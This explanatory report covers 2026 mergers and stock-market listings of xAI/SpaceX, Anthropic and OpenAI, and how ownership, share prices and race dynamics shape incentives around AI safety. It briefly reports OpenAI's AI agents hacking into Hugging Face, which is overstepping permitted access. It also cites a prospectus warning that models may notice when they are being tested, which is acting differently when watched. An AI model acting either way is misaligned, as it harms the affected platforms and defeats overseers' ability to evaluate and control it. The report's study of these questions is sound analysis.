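# Mergers and stock-market listings of frontier AI companies: effects on governance and safety incentives

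## Which frontier AI companies have merged or gone public?

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Until 2026, most of these companies either belonged to a large technology group, as Google DeepMind does to Alphabet, or raised money from private investors. Three of the privately funded companies have since moved towards the stock market. xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. Anthropic, which develops Claude, went public in November with the largest share sale on record. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed draft papers for a listing and expects to list in 2027.

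These mergers and listings matter for safety. Someone at each company decides how long to test a new model and whether to hold it back, and a delay usually costs revenue. A merger or listing can change who appoints these decision-makers, and it changes who loses money when a release is delayed. How much this affects the companies' behavior is harder to determine, and some terms need defining first.

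### What a listing involves

In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on Form S-1. It cannot sell them until the registration takes effect, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. Investors read the part of the form called the prospectus, which describes the company's finances, how it is controlled, and its risk factors, meaning whatever could harm the business.

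A company can also submit a draft confidentially, so that the SEC reviews it before competitors and the public see it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft, which it said gave it the option to go public, though it had not decided to do so. OpenAI announced its own draft a week later, explaining in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

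The company usually grants the banks that organise the sale, called underwriters, an option to buy extra shares at the offer price if demand is strong. Two totals circulate for each of the year's big listings because of this over-allotment option, or greenshoe. SpaceX sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX prices record US$75 billion IPO at US$135 a share*. Israel National News puts the total after the option at $85.7 billion, close to the $86 billion that Financial Express' *SpaceX creates history, raises $ 75 billion* had given for full use of it.

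On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The banks then exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing notice of 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gives a final total of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. The rest, a little under $2 billion, went to existing shareholders, whom WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies as the company's seven founders. Many later articles still give the initial total of $81.3 billion.

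A company can raise money without giving up control by issuing several share classes, which carry different votes or different claims on its profits. SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public, while Musk kept about 82 per cent of the votes. That figure is his share of the votes, not of the company's value, although some reports say that he holds 82 per cent "of SpaceX". His majority makes SpaceX a controlled company, the exchanges' term for a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company may skip some of the exchange's rules on board independence.

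Anthropic used share classes differently. Alongside its public offering, it sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, through a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers that the company does not register with the SEC). ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026) describes these shares as non-voting, so the purchase gave the seven companies a financial stake but no extra say in who runs Anthropic.

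Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's purpose as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Axios said in June that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Anthropic's shares sold above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors may still have paid less because of the duty, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company without it.

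### The deals so far

Musk began combining his companies well before the listings, when xAI bought his social network X in March 2025. SpaceX then absorbed xAI. *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO* (Popa, 2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion, and Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* puts the two companies together at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, before it had set a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began less than four weeks later.

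| Date | Event | Sums | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys X | xAI pays in its own shares | Musk's announcement on X |
| October 2025 | OpenAI turns its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation; a nonprofit keeps control | No share sale to the public | ABC News |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | xAI at $250 billion, the combined company at $1.25 trillion | Popa; Mint |
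| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 | None set | Anthropic |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI announces a confidential draft filing | Valuation at the time: $852 billion | ABC News |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists on Nasdaq at $135 a share | $75 billion, or $85.7 billion after the over-allotment | The Straits Times; Israel National News |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly | None set | Anthropic |
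| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq at $83 a share | $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion after the over-allotment, plus a $26.0 billion private placement | Anthropic |

Before 2026, the largest initial public offering was by the oil company Saudi Aramco, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019. Anthropic's private placement alone was slightly larger.

Valuations need more care than the sums raised because shares can be counted in two ways. The price can be multiplied by the shares that exist today (shares outstanding) or by a total that also includes shares that employees and others may receive later through options and grants (the fully diluted count). The two methods give similar results for SpaceX, $1.77 trillion and about $1.8 trillion, but differ widely for Anthropic. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, gives a fully diluted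 valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts 13.2 billion shares outstanding, worth roughly $1.1 trillion at that price. Freedom Bunker is a blog and a weak source, but its arithmetic is consistent. Adding the 4.9 billion potential shares it lists, about 2 billion of which are reserved for grants not yet made, brings the total to $1.5 trillion at $83 a share.

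Anthropic's $1.5 trillion and SpaceX's $1.77 trillion are different measures of value. SpaceX was worth more when it listed on either measure, but Anthropic broke the record for money raised.

SpaceX shares rose above $200 after the listing, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 in mid-November, according to WGCU. Anthropic shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17.

### What is still pending

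SpaceX may next merge with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company. On 3 December CNBC reported "heated negotiations" aimed at settling terms before Christmas, according to Mint. Both boards have formed special committees, and Musk says he is staying out of the talks because he has an interest in both companies. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders the same day that her committee was making progress but declined to say more. At current prices the deal would combine companies worth about $1.9 trillion and $1.7 trillion. It would still need approval from the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares and from regulators in several countries.

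OpenAI's plans to go public have shifted over the year. In its June statement, the company warned that a listing "may be a while" because some things it wanted to do were likely easier as a private company. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). WGCU reports that OpenAI had been on track to list in 2026, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into a platform for open-source software. By early November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that it expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

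Altman linked the timing to safety in mid-November remarks carried by Askanews' *OpenAI, Altman*, saying that the industry faces crucial safety decisions and that some things are easier to handle in a private company. This is OpenAI's own account of its motives, and other considerations also favour waiting. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* gives an uncertain economy as a second reason to wait. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, flat since September and some 20 per cent below the internal goal. In a memo of 3 December, Brockman told employees to prepare for the scrutiny that comes with being a public company, though OpenAI has not set a date for listing.

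### Why the companies want so much capital

Frontier AI companies merge or go public mainly to pay for computing power. They sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity over several years, before they know how much the models trained on that capacity will earn. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists purchase commitments and leases of more than $70 billion over the next twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and a further $450 billion by 2045.

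Anthropic received $117.6 billion, before fees, from its record offering and the placement together. That more than covers the next year's commitments, but only about a quarter of what falls due by 2030. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. Revenue has grown fast enough to make this conceivable, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The risk is that the payments are fixed even if revenue falls short.

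Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to how much cash it needs. Business Today reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Israel National News reports that Anthropic spent just under $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in those six months, so Business Today can't be right that computing costs caused most of the loss. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a loss of $104 billion over nine months and attributes much of it to a one-off charge. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half.

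OpenAI's need for cash is more immediate. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI will use up about $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It was seeking $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had found $11 billion. This fits poorly with Altman's remark in November that investors' demand for AI companies has, if anything, exceeded supply. It fits better with Friar's comment to the Associated Press in April that public markets are much bigger than private ones and that this matters if computing power is a competitive advantage.

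Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* lists the uses of the proceeds as Starship production and launch sites, the Starlink satellite network, and computing for AI. But SpaceX estimates that AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it could serve, so its case to investors rests heavily on the AI business it acquired four months before the IPO. The company lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

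### Inside a listed group, listed alone, or still private

The AI laboratories at Google, Meta and SpaceX are each part of a larger listed group. Investors cannot buy shares in the laboratory alone, and the group has other sources of income. SpaceX's revenue, for example, comes largely from Starlink. The group's share price therefore need not fall if its models have a bad year. Anthropic's very probably would, because the Claude models are its main source of income.

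Among American companies whose main business is training frontier models, Anthropic is the first to go public. Several reports of its debut made broader claims that are wrong if taken literally. Israel National News describes it as the first of the leading developers of language models to go public, and Business Today as the first major company at the forefront of generative AI to do so. But Google's and Meta's shares have traded for many years, and SpaceX already owned xAI, the developer of Grok, when it listed in June, five months before Anthropic. Two standalone Chinese developers of language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Whether they count as frontier companies depends on how far behind the best models a frontier company can be.

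OpenAI remains private while it prepares to go public. It answers to the nonprofit that controls it and to investors who bought shares in negotiated rounds, and it does not yet face sudden drops in a public share price. Anthropic and SpaceX have published descriptions of their finances, control and risks, but OpenAI's draft prospectus stays confidential until shortly before the company begins to market its shares.

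## How can owners' interests reach the decision to release a model?

Managers decide whether to release an AI model, under a board of directors that can overrule or replace them. Shareholders do not vote on the decision, so they can influence it only indirectly, by choosing the directors or by making the company and its staff lose something they value if a release is delayed. Most of this influence favours an earlier release, but some favours caution, and a stock-market listing can strengthen both.

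### Votes, activists and takeovers

Shareholders who think a company is withholding a profitable model can elect directors who will replace the chief executive. Shareholders could also vote for more caution, but those who bought shares for the return will mostly want the revenue.

Outside investors cannot use this channel at SpaceX or Anthropic. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect four of the seven directors. But the founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity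 first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees, who would all own shares, could use this power against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months for extra tests.

An activist shareholder buys a small stake and campaigns for changes, such as lower costs or faster launches, hoping other shareholders will vote the same way. A takeover bidder offers to buy out the shareholders, usually above the market price. Both approaches become cheaper when the share price falls, so managers who fear them have a reason to avoid a long delay to a release. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore both. If no one has a majority, an activist can still apply pressure with a small stake, but a company worth over $1 trillion is too expensive for almost any bidder.

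### The share price as pay and as currency

Investors without votes still set the share price, and the staff's wealth depends on it. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a postponed launch took 10 per cent off the price, employees would lose an average of over $4 million each on paper. Some might leave, and the company would have to grant the others more shares to keep the value of their pay the same.

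It is less clear how much this sways the people who decide. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that the new wealth will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" at Anthropic, but she also said that many people joined the company because of safety. She and Tallarita were making predictions, since the shares had been trading for only two days. The founders have also pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. This reduces their personal gain from a high share price, though a founder who wants to give away as much as possible would still want one.

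Owners' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year, although other employees could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day. During the lock-up, an accident hurts shareholders who cannot sell as much as a missed launch does. Once it ends, someone who plans to sell soon gains if a release raises the share price now, and avoids the loss if the model causes an accident a year later. Employees who receive their shares in instalments over several years have less of this incentive.

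Companies also use shares to pay for acquisitions, as xAI did when it bought X. The lower the buyer's share price, the larger the stake in itself it has to give up. So unless the deal is in cash, a company in merger talks, as SpaceX is with Tesla, has a reason to avoid bad news until the two sides have agreed how many shares of one company to exchange for each share of the other.

### New money and quarterly figures

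A company that expects to raise money next year has to consider what investors think of it now. In October, a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) said OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had accelerated since it launched GPT-6 Astra. Annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. A recent launch was thus part of OpenAI's case for funding while it was still private. Listing may even weaken this source of influence, because a listed company can sell shares to far more investors and raise enough in one sale to go years without asking for more.

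Listing also creates pressure to meet quarterly forecasts. Analysts forecast a listed company's results, and the share price usually falls when the company misses those forecasts. A four-week delay can push a launch into the next quarter and cause a miss even if it barely changes the year's revenue. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic said in its prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage and hence its revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a steady stream of overlapping releases.

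Investors reacted strongly to Anthropic's figures before the listing. In early October they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell generally on 5 November. Revenue had grown by 47 per cent in the third quarter, but the company had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slower growth partly on the company's models, which users liked less than OpenAI's.

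None of this was a reaction to a safety delay, which investors might treat more kindly. Early estimates of an Anthropic share's value ranged from $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Estimates this far apart depend on guesses about years of growth, so a month's delay should hardly change them unless investors see it as a sign of deeper trouble with the model. Managers can also decline to publish their own forecasts, which leaves them fewer targets to miss.

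### Fixed costs and shared budgets

Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, because its revenue depends mostly on usage while many of its costs are fixed (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It will pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026).

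Anthropic owes $3.1 billion a month whether or not it releases the new model, so this bill adds nothing to the cost of waiting. A delay costs the company the extra profit the model would have earned. But when a company cannot pay its fixed bills without that profit, a delay threatens its survival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel this financial pressure despite their high valuations, on top of the pressure to win the race. A company does not face the financial pressure if it has plenty of cash or a contract that lets it cancel or resell capacity.

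Inside a merged group, the laboratory competes for money with the group's other businesses. A laboratory that has just launched a successful model can make a better case for next year's budget than one that asks for more time, and other parts of the group may be waiting to build the model into their products. But a profitable sister business can fund the laboratory through a delay that would endanger a separate company. The parent could remove most of the pressure to release by fixing the laboratory's budget for several years and funding safety work separately.

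Independent laboratories also have to divide up their money. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic says about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

### Reasons to wait

A company with ample cash can afford to delay a release. Anthropic had $131.8 billion at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and has since raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The total is more than three times what it owes for purchases and leases over the following twelve months, so it does not have to release a model a month early to pay its bills. At the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that its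 improved finances only strengthened its resolve.

That is a promise, and money can pay for faster development as well as for waiting. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own but wants the whole industry to slow down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out to NPR that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals when it held back Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for several months.

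A serious accident would also lower the share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting outstanding shares, so a 10 per cent fall would cost its shareholders about $130 billion. Employees of a listed company can see such a loss within hours, whereas a private company may not have a figure for it until its next funding round.

This incentive has limits, however. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The more a rival's accident would hurt Anthropic, the less of its own value Anthropic can protect by being careful. Investors can also only punish harm that they notice and can trace to a company. The *International AI Safety Report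 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Lawsuits make a company pay for some of the harm it causes outsiders. Insurance would normally cover part of that cost, but Anthropic says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Without insurance, Anthropic would have to pay more of the damages itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it cannot pay more than it has, and victims would bear any damage beyond that. The money from a listing increases the amount it can pay.

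Founders' control allows a founder to delay a model's release despite pressure from impatient investors, but it also allows the founder to release one against everyone's advice. Even with that control, the founder's own fortune still depends on the share price.

### A worked release decision

In an example with invented numbers, a company has a new model ready and can spend four more weeks testing it. The delay would cost $2 billion in profit but cut the chance of a serious accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. To find out what the delay is worth, the company multiplies this two-percentage-point reduction by the loss an accident would cause.

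| Loss that the company counts | Expected saving from waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, its own loss while private | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | Release |
| $120 billion, its own loss once listed | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| $200 billion, the loss to society | $4 billion | $2 billion | Wait |

The company waits if it counts a loss of more than $100 billion. While private, it releases the model, although waiting would be worth twice as much to society as it costs. Once listed, it waits, but only because listing raises the company's own loss so much and leaves the cost of delay unchanged. If the delay also made the company miss a quarterly forecast and lose some staff, bringing the cost to $3 billion, the listed company would release the model too, even though society would still be better off waiting.

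A listing is unlikely to triple a real company's loss. Investors already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by the end of its first day of trading the valuation had less than doubled. The rest of the threefold increase in the loss would have to come from managers taking the loss more seriously once they can see it in the share price.

The company also has to estimate the probabilities. If its managers believe that testing would cut the risk only from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent, waiting would save the listed company only $0.6 billion, so it releases the model. Such estimates are hard to check. Anthropic says in its prospectus that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. People who would profit from a release have a reason to believe the lower estimate of the risk, so the share price may influence the decision without anyone deliberately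 choosing money over safety.

### The race model

The cost of waiting depends on what rivals do in those four weeks, though the example treats it as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

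A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

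Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely, by ε, in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with *n* equally careful teams this happens one time in *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

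*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about causing a disaster if it does, but it gains just as much from cutting safety. Greater enmity raises that gain. With µ = 2 and full enmity, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With four teams the risk is 50 per cent, and two teams take every precaution. If the five teams were half as hostile to each other, the risk would be 20 per cent.

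Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close. For two teams with µ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows its own, and 42 per cent when all are public. At low enmity and low µ, however, public information can be safer than private information.

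This result also assumes that even the smallest lead wins the race. In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that public information is often safer when luck also affects who wins, because teams that are far apart then compete less hard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms can more easily hold back if each can see the other's progress, because neither can then secretly build a lead. AI companies overtake one another and customers can switch between them, so a small lead rarely decides who wins. The finding about information therefore deserves less weight than those about enmity and the number of teams.

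*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, better-paid one that could cause them a setback later. The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the two risk levels they had planned to compare. Unplanned analyses showed that participants were clearly more likely to take the unsafe step after their opponent did. The evidence that being behind also made them take risks was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

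### What a merger or listing changes in the race

A merger between two frontier laboratories would leave fewer teams in the race and, in most versions of the model, lower the risk. Later models give results in the same direction. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates an illustrative probability of catastrophe of 53 per cent with two competing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario, so only the differences are informative. But SpaceX was not training frontier models when it bought xAI, so that merger gave one team a richer owner without reducing the number of teams.

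A listing also gives a firm more money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more money per firm always speeds up development but can make it safer or more dangerous. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can afford to spend on both speed and safety.

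The effect of a listing on enmity depends on who controls the votes. Axios expects most large investors to own shares in all the big AI companies. Such investors would care little about which company wins but a great deal about an accident that hurts every company, so enmity would be low if they were in control. They do not control SpaceX or Anthropic, where the founders have most of their wealth in one company. The voting arrangements that protect these founders from impatient shareholders also deny control to the shareholders who would gain most from a slower race.

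Greater scrutiny after a listing could make ignoring safety riskier for the company. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which customers may discover that a developer ignored safety and then refuse to use its products, so a higher chance of discovery makes the unsafe choice less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are more likely to hold back when they give more weight to future profits, which ample cash encourages and quarterly targets discourage.

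Even if a listing made one company much more careful, its rivals could limit the benefit. In Gan's calculation, three laboratories each put half of their computing power into making models more capable. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low share would reduce the probability to 6 per cent.

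## What happened at earlier companies that listed or were bought?

SpaceX and Anthropic listed too recently for anyone to measure how listing changed them. But economists have followed thousands of older companies through listings and buyouts, recording what they invented, how much they invested and how often their workers were hurt. Most of this research suggests that a listing makes a company invest less and invent less boldly. The findings on safety are mixed. None of the studies covers AI companies, so two cases are also useful: DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought, and Boeing, whose critics trace two fatal crashes to a merger.

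### Inventions and inventors

It is hard to tell how a listing affects a company's research. Companies tend to go public soon after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private. Comparing them with companies that filed for a listing and then withdrew doesn't solve the problem, because a company may withdraw when its prospects have worsened.

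*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) uses short-term market swings to estimate the effect of listing. After filing to list, a company spends some weeks marketing its shares, and it is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls during those weeks. Two similar companies can therefore file a few months apart, and one lists while the other doesn't, just because of that timing. If companies that filed before the index rose later invent less than those that filed before it fell, the listing is the likely cause. The method assumes that a brief market swing doesn't affect what a company invents years later, except through the listing.

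Bernstein studied American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Going public lowered the quality of a company's own inventions by about 40 per cent, measured by how often later patents cited them, while the number of patents hardly changed. Many skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from outside.

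If frontier AI companies behave the same way, Anthropic could keep releasing models at its usual pace while losing some of the people who do its most speculative research, some of which is about safety. But patents are a poor record of safety work, and Bernstein's results don't show whether the inventors who left were more cautious than those who replaced them. The result also applies best to companies that might have stayed private after a few bad weeks in the stock market.

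### Investment

Safety work resembles an investment, since the company pays for it now and benefits later, if at all. If listed companies neglect investments, they may well neglect safety too. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matched 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 private ones between 2002 and 2011. Each pair was in the same industry, and neither company had more than twice the other's assets when they were matched.

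The private companies added an average of 6.8 per cent of their total assets a year in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, compared with 3.7 per cent for the listed ones. The researchers used sales growth as a measure of new opportunities. For the same rise in sales growth, private companies increased their investment about four times as much as listed ones.

Asker and colleagues tested whether pressure from the stock market, rather than wasteful spending by private companies, explained why listed companies responded less to investment opportunities. They compared industries by how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news. Where prices hardly reacted, listed and private companies responded to opportunities alike. Where prices reacted more, listed companies responded less, while private companies' response did not change. This is good evidence of short-term pressure. In an earlier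 survey that the paper cites, most managers also said they would avoid a worthwhile project if it meant missing the quarter's earnings forecast.

The researchers also studied companies that went public without raising new money, so only their ownership changed. These companies invested more in the five years before listing than afterwards.

However, the matched companies were mostly small. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities about four times as strongly as other listed companies, and more strongly than the private companies in the sample. Anthropic and SpaceX are far larger than almost any company in that top tenth. The data leave out spending on research and development, which matters more to an AI company than buildings do. The paper also cites contrary findings from other researchers that listed natural-gas producers reacted more strongly to gas prices than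 private ones did, and that manufacturers did not become more productive after leaving the stock market.

### Do founders' votes weaken the pressure?

These results don't directly show what happens when a founder keeps control through shares with extra votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, but other research offers indirect evidence. *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) finds that American companies whose shares carry unequal votes have fewer short-term institutional investors and are less likely to become takeover targets. This suggests that founders' extra votes protect managers from the pressure that Asker and colleagues describe.

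But the protection also covers bad decisions. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) finds that the more insiders' voting power exceeds their financial stake, the more chief executives are paid and the more often they make acquisitions that lower the company's value. So the effect on safety depends largely on the founder.

### Injuries at work

Workplace injury records are the closest thing to a large dataset on how ownership affects safety. American employers have to keep them, and there are enough injuries to compare companies.

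Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared listed companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that barely meets those forecasts is more likely to have cut costs or pushed its staff to do so. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with about 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces.

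Companies that only just met their earnings targets had injury rates roughly 12 per cent higher, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. This fits the idea that managers under pressure spend less on safety and speed up the work. The finding doesn't prove that the targets caused the injuries, and because all the companies were listed, it doesn't show how private companies would have behaved.

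The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three cases, managers face more pressure from others to prevent injuries.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied the opposite of a listing: American companies that private-equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Private-equity firms buy whole companies with investors' money and usually sell them some years later. The researchers compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after it.

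Injuries fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 per hundred employees a year, or 11 to 15 per cent of the earlier rate. At a workplace with 448 employees, the average in the sample, that means three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year under the new owners, who may have needed time to reorganise the work. Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, and the chance of finding a serious one fell by more than a fifth. This suggests that companies weren't just reporting fewer injuries.

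It is less clear why injuries fell after these buyouts. They fell furthest at companies with many analysts and fast-trading shareholders, where short-term pressure had probably been strongest. Cohn and colleagues found no change after buyouts of companies that were already private, as one would expect if leaving the stock market helped, though that sample was small. One former private-equity executive told them that buyers sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years, a freedom listed companies don't have. But executives also described closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business, and either could prevent injuries without any change in pressure from investors. The researchers call the explanation based on short-term pressure speculative.

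Coal mining provides more direct evidence against listed ownership. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety became much worse in American coal mines under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They attribute the difference partly to shareholders knowing less than managers about conditions in the mines, and partly to private owners' ties with local communities.

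By contrast, a broader comparison, *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), found that listed companies have fewer injuries than comparable private ones, and attributes the difference to closer scrutiny by the press and regulators. In the raw data, listed companies had about 8 per cent fewer injuries per hour worked, and about 6 per cent fewer of the more serious ones. Regulators were more likely to make unscheduled inspections of listed companies and fined them more for the violations they found. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, as expected if press coverage had been keeping them down.

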